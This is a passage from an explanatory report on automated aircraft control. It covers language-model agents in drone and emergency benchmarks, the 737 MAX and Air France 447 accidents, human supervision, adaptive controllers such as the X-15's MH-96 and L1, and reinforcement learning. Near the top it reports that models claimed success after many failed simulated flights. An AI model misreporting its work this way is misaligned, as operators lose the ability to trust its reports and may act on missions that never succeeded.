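In two thirds of the 1,604 failed runs, the models achieved every critical goal but left other items unfinished. They often skipped steps they had carried out in another run of the same task. Other failures involved plausible but wrong reasoning. One model saw an active electrical fire warning and decided it was probably left over from a fire that was already out. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 40 percent of the time on 20 tasks where general knowledge tended to conflict with the handbook, compared with 80 percent on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard.

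Yuan and colleagues gave the models no handbook procedures or checklists, and the models would probably have done better with them. But a conventional program can run a checklist without skipping a step, so language models are more likely to be useful for recognising which checklist applies, or for handling emergencies that have none. The benchmark doesn't measure either ability separately.

Language models are also weak at timing. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, had language models command drones through a conventional autopilot in 1,010 simulated flights. Eight of 11 models passed at least 90 percent of six routine missions on one type of autopilot, and seven did on another. When the scoring also counted how long the drone held its position in the first mission, only one model reached 90 percent on the first autopilot and three on the second.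 The hold was supposed to last about ten seconds, but it came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials. A language model has no clock and can register that time has passed only when it makes another call to the software.

The models also reported success after 62 of 124 failed flights. In 28 of these cases, the researchers traced the mistake to a message from their own software. Most often this was the word "success", which the software sent when the autopilot accepted a command, before the drone had moved. The other 34 false reports originated with the model. The conventional remedy for both problems is to have ordinary code run the timer and check the aircraft's position before declaring the mission complete.

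These results are still much better than those in *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), where the best pair of models completed 40 percent of its simulated missions. The missions and models differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress.

There is less reason to use a language model in the faster control loops. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on predicting an aircraft's next position and attitude from recorded flights. In a closer comparison of a few models, including the now dated GPT-4o, average errors were 7 to 10 in cruise and descent but more than 13 in climb and approach. A specialised forecasting program's average errors stayed below 8 throughout. The test didn't cover choosing actions, but a controller that predicts the aircraft's motion badly on approach is unlikely to correct it well.

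Language models have a clearer advantage when the choice depends on what a place is used for. A school playground may be flat enough to land on, but landing there on a weekday morning could injure children. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, gave a model 200 sets of four possible landing sites for a drone, with aerial or satellite images and information about nearby facilities. The model accepted the best site and rejected the worst in 68 percent of cases in Potsdam and 67 percent in Nanjing. It rejected the best site or accepted the worst in 11 and 8 percent, respectively. Without the information about nearby facilities, it was right in only 40 and 44 percent of cases.

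Most of the model's errors involved subtle clues about time or context. In one case, it gave too little weight to a statement that a square was empty at 5 a.m. Hua and colleagues calculate that the error rate falls to 5 percent when 80 such "edge cases" are excluded, which they describe as high reliability under typical conditions. But those cases make up 40 percent of the test, and the figures imply that the model got about 16 percent of them wrong. They are also the cases that most require an understanding of context, the main reason for using a language model to choose a landing site.

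## Passing authority between human and machine

A controller's decision has no effect unless its command reaches the control surfaces. Whoever's command does reach them has authority over the aircraft, and authority can pass between people and computers many times in a flight. They can also share it, with a pilot moving one surface while a computer moves another. The main arrangements differ in what they demand of the person:

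| What the machine does | Example | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | TCAS tells a pilot to climb | Decide whether to comply, then fly the manoeuvre |
| Acts unless someone stops it | An autopilot follows a route | Notice a wrong action and stop it |
| Hands back control | An autopilot disconnects when its sensors disagree | Take over, often without warning |
| Overrides the pilot | The A321's stall protection lowers the nose despite the pilot's stick | Find a way to disable it if it is wrong |

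In some systems, either the machine or the human can initiate a transfer of authority. Autoland, for example, can take over by itself, but a conscious pilot can disengage it. An override can also blend the pilot's and the machine's commands instead of replacing one with the other.

### The 737 MAX: stopping a function that restarts

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose further up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counter this. It lowers the nose by turning the stabiliser, the main horizontal surface of the tail. The pilot's control column moves only the elevator, the smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabiliser.

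MCAS worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But using the switches reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later if the angle of attack still read high. Each activation could move the stabiliser through up to 2.5 of its 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel. Briefly touching the switch after the first activation could leave a pilot worse off than not touching it, because the touch allowed a second activation.

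Lion Air 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack vane reading about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted. The two pilots' displays also showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain pulled the column back within two seconds but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had stopped.

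The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, and then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The captain countered it repeatedly, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to counter MCAS. The pull needed on the column rose above 100 pounds (45 kilograms), and the aircraft hit the sea a minute after the handover. All 189 people aboard died.

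Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They took 3 minutes 40 seconds to recognise the problem, used two cutout switches to disconnect the trim motor, and landed safely. Their fault report didn't mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack vane read 59 degrees higher than the right one. After two MCAS activations, the crew apparently used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, as instructions issued after the Lion Air crash required. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, so they had to keep pulling back on the control column. Without the motor, they could move the stabiliser only with a hand wheel, which is very hard to turn at high speed. About 32 seconds before impact, they apparently reconnected the motor and briefly trimmed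 the nose up. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating would have required less than one failure in 10 million flight hours, which generally means using two sensors. The lower rating depended on Boeing's assumption, which followed FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the movement, respond within about three seconds and trim away the force on the column.

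Boeing tested how pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. The NTSB found that these tests left out the stick shaker and the speed and height alerts, which a false reading from the angle-of-attack vane also triggers. The test pilots therefore faced a much easier problem than the accident crews.

A rough calculation shows how much the design demanded of them. Over 17 years and 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off, mostly because of angle-of-attack faults. That is about one per 10 million hours. MCAS used one of the two vanes on each flight, so about half of these faults would reach it, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, so the proportion of crews who lost control after such a fault would have to be below

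10⁻⁹ / (5 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.02

or one in 50. On the three flights described here, two crews lost control. Three flights are a tiny sample, but if the true proportion were one in 50, the chance of at least two losses in three would be only about one in 800.

The official findings differ on how much weight to give the crews. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. They judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, and the flight manual and pilot training had not covered it. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that Ethiopia's investigators gave a single probable cause, which was the repeated MCAS commands triggered by the false reading.

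The NTSB objected that following the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that the French investigators also thought the Ethiopian report neglected human factors. A safety case requires that nearly every crew could recover, though the NTSB may be right that recovery was possible. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both vanes, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and leaves the pilot enough elevator to overcome it.

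### Air France 447: four minutes after the autopilot let go

On Air France 447, the automation withdrew instead of persisting. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes, and the airspeed readings stopped agreeing. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The French accident investigator BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives these timings:

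| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot calls out the loss of airspeed |
| About 31 seconds | The left airspeed display recovers |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously, for 54 seconds |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
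| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people aboard |

The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. When the stall warning sounded, the co-pilot applied full power and kept raising the nose, although a pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall.

The cockpit gave the crew poor information. No message clearly showed that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots where to steer, repeatedly disappeared and reappeared, and may have made the nose-up commands seem right. The stall warning was also misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again.

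The BEA concluded that the crew never understood they had lost only their airspeed readings, or that they had stalled. It found that neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual flying at high altitude. As with MCAS, the safety assessment had classed the failure as "major" on the assumption that pilots would keep control and quickly find the right procedure.

Keeping the autopilot connected might have been safer. The aircraft was level, with suitable power and its nose about 2.5 degrees up, and every airspeed display recovered within about a minute. A simple backup mode that held pitch and power and kept the wings level could probably have flown the aircraft until then, because none of those tasks needs an airspeed reading. The mode would have needed a time limit, since a fixed pitch and power setting doesn't suit every weight or all turbulence.

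In 2023, a French court acquitted Airbus and Air France because it found "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the 2009 crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, an appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", as quoted in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported. The conviction concerns legal responsibility and doesn't conflict with the BEA's finding that the pilots' inputs caused the stall.

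### When the radio link fails

If a remotely supervised aircraft loses its radio link, all authority passes to the computer on board, which follows a lost-link plan. Typically, the aircraft waits briefly in case the signal returns, climbs, flies to a preset point and circles there. If the signal still doesn't return, the aircraft lands by itself or ends the flight over empty ground.

It climbs because hills and the curve of the Earth block radio signals. Over flat ground, the distance to the radio horizon is roughly

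d = 4.1 √h

where d is in kilometres and h is the aircraft's height in metres. At 1,000 metres the range is about 130 kilometres, and at 4,600 metres it is about 280.

A lost-link plan can become outdated as the aircraft moves. Suppose the crew load a plan at take-off that sends the aircraft straight to a meeting point at a height of 600 metres. An hour later, an 800-metre ridge lies between the aircraft and that point. If the radio fails there, an otherwise working aircraft will follow the plan into the ridge. Crews can avoid this by updating the plan during the flight, or the computer can check the route against terrain, fuel and weather before following it.

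A plan can also be unsuitable because it assumes that only the radio has failed. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB found that the pilot's console had locked up, so the pilot moved control to a second console that a colleague had been using for the camera. The lever that had adjusted the lens opening on that console now controlled the engine's fuel, and it was in the cutoff position. The pilot hadn't followed the checklist for matching the levers, and the engine stopped.

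The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why, and shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the lost-link plan, in which the drone would climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until someone restored contact. Without engine power, the drone couldn't climb. It glided below the ground station's line of sight, and the crew could no longer reach it. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB blamed the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control room. But the plan also did not cover a stopped engine, and the console accepted the transfer with the fuel lever at cutoff. A simple check could have blocked the transfer until the levers matched.

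### One pilot awake in cruise

Airlines need extra pilots on long flights so that two can stay at the controls while others rest. If one pilot could fly the cruise alone, two might be enough for some of these flights. Airbus has explored this idea for the A350, and Dassault for its Falcon 10X business jet.

EASA commissioned a study of flights in which one pilot rests while the other flies, and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, it wasn't possible to show that these flights would be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated without anyone noticing, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. The resting pilot might also need time to become fully alert after waking.

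The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and had campaigned against leaving one pilot alone at the controls, welcomed EASA's finding. The manufacturers argue that new cockpits could monitor the pilot's alertness and handle more failures automatically. EASA's conclusion doesn't rule this out, but the new equipment would have to manage any problem until the second pilot had returned and understood it. Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls, and it was already falling out of control when the captain got back after a minute and a half.

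### Does a human supervisor make autonomy safe?

People often defend autonomous aircraft by pointing out that a human can step in. For that to make a flight safe, four things must be true:

1. The supervisor is paying attention when the machine goes wrong.
2. The supervisor has the information to recognise the problem.
3. There is enough time to understand it and act.
4. The supervisor's action works, and interventions prevent more accidents than they cause.

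Attention fades when little happens. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. A supervisor of a reliable aircraft might wait years for a serious failure. But the crews in the three airliner crashes noticed within seconds that something was wrong, so inattention doesn't explain those crashes.

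On the 737 MAX, one false reading from an angle-of-attack vane set off several alerts, and the crews had trouble working out what was wrong. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. Better displays would help, and the NTSB recommended tools that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A remote supervisor has less information than a pilot in the cockpit, who can also feel the aircraft move.

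The time a supervisor needs depends on whether they have to react or diagnose. The Lion Air captain pulled the column within two seconds, but the previous day's crew needed 220 seconds to understand the same fault. Air France 447 left its flight envelope in less than a minute. The cargo aeroplane on its approach was fifty seconds from touchdown, so a supervisor who needed 220 seconds would be too late.

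Supervisors can also turn a safe situation into an accident, as WK050's pilot did by cutting the engine during a climb. Let f be the chance per flight that the machine fails dangerously, s the chance that the supervisor then saves the aircraft, and w the chance that the supervisor wrecks a flight that would otherwise have been safe. The total risk is

f (1 − s) + w

so the supervisor improves safety only if s f is greater than w. If each of the first three conditions holds 90 percent of the time, and the right action then works 90 percent of the time, s is about 0.66. With f at one in 1,000, the supervisor is worth having unless he or she wrecks more than one safe flight in about 1,500. If better software reduces f to one in a million, that limit becomes one in 1.5 million. The supervisor will also have had less practice by then.

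The best evidence for human supervision is that people save aircraft. The Lufthansa 1829 commander pulled out of a dive that the computers had started. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew landed the same aircraft with a fault that nobody had trained them for. Crash investigations can't provide a reliable value for s because they undercount such rescues, which may produce only a short fault report. Engineers could measure s better by giving ordinary crews unexpected faults in a simulator, with every alert that the real fault would produce.

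If aircraft share software, a person supervising several at once is less likely to rescue one that fails. Amazon's two drones failed within minutes of each other, and each fell too quickly for anyone to diagnose the fault. A person can help with slower failures, but only if the machine can keep the aircraft safe for the minutes a diagnosis may take.

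## Controllers that adapt in flight

An elevator movement that pitches the cargo aeroplane gently at 78 knots has about four times the effect at 156. Most autopilots therefore look up their gains in a table for each speed and height. The table needs correct air data, and it doesn't cover an aeroplane that has lost half its aileron. An adaptive controller changes its gains according to how the aircraft is responding. It doesn't have to locate the fault first, because an unexpected response is enough to start the adjustment.

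### Following a reference model

The standard method is model-reference adaptive control, and roll is the simplest case. Let x be the roll rate in degrees per second and u the aileron deflection in degrees:

ẋ = a x + b u

Here a describes how strongly the air damps the roll, and b is the effect of the ailerons. The controller knows neither number. The engineer specifies the desired response to a commanded roll rate r as a reference model, a small simulation that runs alongside the real aircraft:

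ẋ_m = a_m (r − x_m)

The controller applies u = k_x x + k_r r. If a is −1, b is 4 and a_m is 2, gains of k_x = −0.25 and k_r = 0.5 make the aircraft match the model exactly. If damage then halves b, k_x must change to −0.5 and k_r to 1. With the old gains, the aircraft reaches only two thirds of the commanded roll rate.

The controller corrects this using the error e = x − x_m and an update law:

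k̇_x = −γ e x

k̇_r = −γ e r

The constant γ sets how fast the gains change. If the aircraft rolls right too slowly, e is negative and r is positive, so k_r rises.

To show that the error shrinks, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity rather like energy that is zero only when everything is right. Write k̃_x and k̃_r for the differences between the gains and their right values. The error then obeys

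ė = −a_m e + b (k̃_x x + k̃_r r)

and a suitable Lyapunov function is

V = e²/2 + (b/2γ)(k̃_x² + k̃_r²)

When V is differentiated, the update law cancels every term that contains an unknown gain error, which leaves

V̇ = −a_m e²

V never grows, so the error and the gains stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the integral of e² over time is finite. Since e's rate of change is bounded, e must shrink to zero.

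The proof holds even if the gains never reach their correct values. In a long, steady roll with a small γ, the damaged aircraft's gains settle at about −0.14 and 0.64 instead of the correct −0.5 and 1. The roll rate then matches the command exactly, but the aircraft responds to the next command more slowly than it did before adapting. Only varied commands give the controller enough information to find both gains.

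The argument depends on these assumptions:

- a and b are constant, and the controller knows the sign of b (which way the ailerons roll the aircraft).
- The equation for ẋ is complete, with no actuator lag or bending of the structure.
- Some fixed pair of gains would match the model exactly.
- There are no gusts and no sensor errors.
- The ailerons always deliver the deflection u.
- The command r stays within bounds.

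Aircraft control was the first use of this approach, and the first designs based on Lyapunov functions date from 1966, according to *Adaptive Control* (2024). These designs replaced the MIT rule, which adjusted the gains to reduce the squared error but didn't guarantee stability. The assumptions remained a problem because every real aircraft breaks several of them.

### Drift, missing dynamics and saturation

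Sensor noise alone can make the gains drift. In level flight, r and x_m are both zero, so the measured error is simply the gyroscope's reading y, and the update law becomes

k̇_x = −γ y²

This is never positive, so noise in either direction pushes k_x towards stronger feedback. If γ is 0.001 and gusts and vibration keep the reading at a typical 2 degrees per second, k_x falls by about 14 every hour.

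In the ideal equation this would do no harm, because stronger feedback only makes the roll settle faster. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed what happens when the equation is incomplete, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their best-known example has the same simple part as the damaged aeroplane, ẋ = −x + 2u, followed by a much faster lag like that of an actuator. The right k_x for their reference model was −1, and the system stayed stable until k_x reached −17, so a fixed controller would have had a large margin.

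The adaptive controller could use up all of it. A command that oscillated 2.6 times a second was enough to cause this, because at that frequency the extra lag makes the aircraft respond in the opposite direction to the command. No gain can correct this, but the update law keeps increasing the gains. A small, persistent disturbance in the measured output could also push the gains past the limit. At the drift rate above, the damaged aeroplane's gains would reach the limit in about 70 minutes.

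Saturation, when a control surface reaches its limit, can cause instability much faster. Suppose the damaged aeroplane's ailerons stop at 20 degrees, which limits its roll rate to 40 degrees per second, but the command is 50. The error can't disappear, so the controller keeps changing the gains even though the ailerons can't move any further. After three seconds, k_x has gone from −0.25 to about +0.96. The feedback now reinforces the roll instead of opposing it, and the aircraft is unstable because −1 + 2 × 0.96 is greater than zero.

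To address these problems, engineers can ignore errors smaller than a threshold (a dead zone), limit how far the gains may move, or add a term that pulls the gains back towards their starting values. Each remedy makes the controller less able to adapt. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth limit on the gains can protect against missing dynamics, but their proof covers only linear systems with constant properties and fully measured states.

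### The X-15 and its self-adjusting gain

The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 released at about 45,000 feet. It was a demanding test for adaptive control because its controls had to work both in thick air and in a near-vacuum. One of the three aircraft, X-15-3, carried an adaptive system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the system performed over 65 flights, at altitudes up to 354,200 feet.

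The MH-96, the controller on one of the three X-15s, compared the aircraft's rotation with a reference model and multiplied the error by a variable gain. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. It had no Lyapunov-based update law and needed no air data or accurate aerodynamic model. During re-entry, it damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain systems on the other two X-15s, and pilots preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere.

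In practice, the gain was usually some way from the point where oscillation starts. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise resembled oscillation, so the gain changer reduced the gain. During re-entry the gain could stay too high, because slack in the mechanical controls hid the start of the oscillation. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll but could move at only 26 degrees per second. On two flights, pitch commands used all of that available rate, and the pilot briefly lost control in roll. Saturated signals had hidden the oscillation from the gain changer, so it increased the gain when it should have reduced it.

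On 15 November 1967, X-15-3 broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to an experiment in the wingtip. One minute after release, the motor of the experiment's moving probe began to arc, and the electrical disturbance lasted almost three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the probe because it wasn't considered critical to flight.

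Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft was slowly yawing to the right. He switched the main attitude display to a rarely used precision mode, and evidence suggests he later responded to it as if it were in its normal mode. He also took manual control of the small thrusters that steer the aircraft in thin air, but apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96. Ground controllers had seen erratic data and heard his reports, but told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

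The aircraft came out of the spin in an inverted dive after three turns. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to the loads from this oscillation, which disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the clear signs of a malfunction.

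The adaptive gain may also have contributed before the spin. The system used the gain to decide when to engage the thrusters, and on another flight electrical noise had reduced the gain so far that the pilot gave up on the automatic thrusters. The probe's arcing could therefore have taken away control by lowering the gain while the thrusters still worked.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give a different account in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading and then spun, much as the real one had. A modern model-reference controller completed the simulated flight under the same fault. It estimated how much of the error came from saturated actuators and adapted only to the rest, which avoids the runaway gains in the aileron example.

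The improvement in the design is real, but the simulation is weak evidence about the cause. The 80 percent loss was an assumption. The simulation didn't reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin, and it left out the misread display and the advice from the ground. The paper concludes that a modern controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely, which is far more than a test of one assumed fault can show.

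As of 2014, X-15 Flight 3-65 was the only accident that had killed crew aboard an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues). Few crewed vehicles have used adaptive control, so the lack of other fatal accidents is weak evidence that it is safe. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the agency's Space Launch System rocket still borrows adaptive control concepts from the MH-96.

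### NASA's neural-network F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew a heavily modified F-15 with an inversion controller, the type used on the YFQ-42A, and added neural networks that adapted in flight. Each of these simple networks multiplied its inputs, such as the pitch error, by adjustable weights and added the results, so the weights acted like the gains k_x and k_r. The update law was also similar, with dead zones, limits on the weights and a damping term to prevent drift.

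The first test simulated a jammed left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found no consistent improvement from adaptation. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 percent. But one pilot experienced a side-to-side oscillation in two of three tests and rated precise roll control at 7.

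The researchers traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll errors into pitch. A second weight could have compensated, but it barely changed because the roll errors stayed inside its dead zone even while the aircraft oscillated. A smaller dead zone would have let that weight change, but also made the system more sensitive to ordinary errors.

The pilots had adapted too. One first rated the jammed aircraft 6 and 5 on two parts of the task, then gave both a better rating of 3 on a later flight without the neural network. This left less for the network to improve, so a test of adaptation needs to control for the pilot's practice.

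A second test made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how its canards, the small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to angle of attack. These are the margins that Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured for the most severe setting flown both ways:

| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of loop gain before instability | 18% | 44% |
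| Phase margin | 17.4 degrees | 46.3 degrees |
| Equivalent extra delay before instability | 0.15 seconds | 0.21 seconds |

The percentages and delays are derived from Bosworth's figures. Adaptation clearly helped, but the weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its margin against high-frequency oscillation shrank. The update law responded only to the tracking error, so it could not detect the shrinking margin until an oscillation began.

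### Landing with most of a wing missing

In April 2008, in demonstrations for a DARPA programme, Rockwell Collins ejected part of the right wing of a small, jet-powered model of an F/A-18 fighter in flight. The missing part accounted for 41 percent of the wing's area moment (area weighted by distance from the fuselage) on one flight and 60 percent on another. The aircraft landed itself both times.

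*Damage Tolerant Flight Control Systems for Unmanned Aircraft* (Gavrilets, 2008) describes a two-part design. The first part regained control in about a second by changing the attitude of the whole aircraft, so that airflow over the fuselage and remaining surfaces supplied some of the missing force. The second, a model-reference adaptive controller, restored precision over about a minute. On the 60 percent flight, it raised the inner-loop gain by 40 percent, and the typical roll error fell from 4.1 to 2.4 degrees. The height error on final approach was less than a foot.

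The first part contributed most to saving the aircraft. The damage had saturated the roll controls, so higher gains alone would not have helped. When the team briefly switched this part off, the model banked to 90 degrees and lost height. Changing the attitude took the controls out of saturation, which restored one of the conditions for the Lyapunov argument.

FlightGlobal later reported a landing with 60 percent of the right wing, 30 percent of the right rudder and 30 percent of the right stabiliser gone. These flights show that such landings are possible, but not how often they would succeed. In the company's simulations with varied wind and turbulence, the aircraft survived 90 percent of the time with 30 percent damage. If both damage percentages measure the same thing, either good conditions helped the aircraft survive 60 percent damage or the simulation was too pessimistic.

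### L1 control and its critics

L1 adaptive control tries to adapt quickly without making the control surfaces oscillate. Return to the roll equation, assume that the controller knows b, and combine everything that differs from the reference model into one unknown, σ. With no roll command,

ẋ = −a_m x + b (u + σ)

A fast estimator computes σ̂ from the difference between the predicted and measured motion. The controller cancels σ̂ only after a low-pass filter has removed its rapid changes:

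u̇ = −ω (u + σ̂)

A larger ω cancels disturbances sooner but leaves less protection against lags that the model omits.

NASA tested L1 on a remotely piloted, 5.5 percent scale model of an airliner. Gregory, Xargay and colleagues report piloted landings from an offset approach and flights over a wide range of conditions in *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*. According to the University of Illinois' *Applications in Flight Control*, the controller kept the model safe and predictable after component failures and beyond the stall, and reduced the pilot's workload. Of the nine controllers that qualified for flight tests on this aircraft, L1 was the only one that pilots cleared for stalls. The US Air Force Test Pilot School later flew L1 on a crewed Learjet, including eight touch-and-go landings, some with simulated failures.

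In *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (2011), Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues also put the Rohrs counterexample into the control loop of a small drone, and the drone remained stable. Lena Valavani, who had helped devise the counterexample, co-wrote the paper.

The main criticism is that L1 hardly adapts. If the estimator is so fast that σ̂ equals σ, then b(u + σ̂) is the same as ẋ + a_m x. Substituting this into the filter equation and integrating gives

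u = −(ω/b)(x + a_m ∫x dt)

In 2014, Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley objected that this is a proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, a long-established design. The same year, Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and colleagues argued that the filter makes tracking worse than in ordinary model-reference control, and that very fast adaptation can cause numerical problems.

L1's developers, led by Naira Hovakimyan at Illinois, consider a predictable limit the purpose of the design. They argue that the filter separates the speed of adaptation from robustness, so engineers can calculate margins in advance, which they couldn't do for earlier adaptive controllers. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the fast estimator adds anything. The flight tests don't settle this, because a well-chosen fixed controller might have done equally well. A fairer flight test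 would compare L1 with the fixed controller it approximates, using the same faults and pilots who don't know which controller is active.

### Learning a model during the flight

Some newer controllers update a whole model of the aircraft. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project aimed to replace much of the wind-tunnel work on a new design by modelling the aerodynamics in flight. The thesis *L1 adaptive control within Learn-to-Fly* describes flight tests that used L1 control to provide robustness while the model was still uncertain.

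*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns the difference between a simple physics model and a small quadcopter's real motion, adds it to a simulator, and retrains the control policy there while the drone is flying. The policy adjusted to new disturbances, such as wind or an added load, within five seconds of training. Its hovering error was up to 81 percent lower than that of a planning controller with L1 adaptation. However, the drone flew in a laboratory, where a bad update is tolerable, and the method has no guarantee like the one the Lyapunov argument provides.

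### Which controller did the test cover?

A fixed-gain controller flies with the same gains that engineers tested, but an adaptive controller's behaviour also depends on everything that has happened since its last reset. In the F-15 flights with a simulated jammed stabilator, the failures had almost identical effects on small manoeuvres, but the controller ended up with different weights for each of the two pilots, and only one pilot's weights produced the oscillation.

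Limiting each weight doesn't make exhaustive testing practical. The F-15 had 23 adjustable weights, so testing only the combinations in which every weight is at its upper or lower limit would take 2²³, or about 8.4 million, cases at each speed and height. Even those tests could miss instability, because a system can be stable at every fixed setting of its gains and still become unstable while they change. Bosworth calculated the F-15's margins with the weights held at their average values. Comparisons at several moments suggested this was reasonable for those flights, but the calculation doesn't cover weights the aircraft hadn't reached.

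Engineers can freeze the weights once the error is small. This gives them a fixed controller to analyse, but it can't respond to further damage. Bosworth suggested feeding a measurement of the stability margin into the adaptation. The F-15 could then have stopped raising its gains before the margin became too small, provided it could measure the margin in normal flight, without the pilots' test manoeuvres.

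## Controllers learned in simulation

Unlike an adaptive controller, a frozen learned controller flies with the same parameters its makers tested. Those parameters often come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score, and gradually changes its policy to score higher. How well the policy flies a real aircraft depends on how realistic the simulator is and what the score rewards.

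### Trial and error

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best expected total, as dynamic programming does for ACAS X. It doesn't need a table of states, because the simulator supplies the next state whenever the policy tries an action. After each step the simulator also gives a reward r, a number that the designer has defined. Training tries to maximise the expected value of

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

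where γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

The policy network starts with random parameters, and the simulated aircraft soon crashes. A separate network, the critic, learns to predict R from each state. Suppose the critic predicts −20, the policy happens to try a little more throttle, and R turns out to be −12. The action did 8 points better than expected, so the training program makes it more likely in that state:

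w ← w + α A ∇_w log π_w(a | s)

Here w stands for the network's parameters, A is the 8-point advantage, and α sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇_w is the direction in which changing w most increases the probability of action a in state s.

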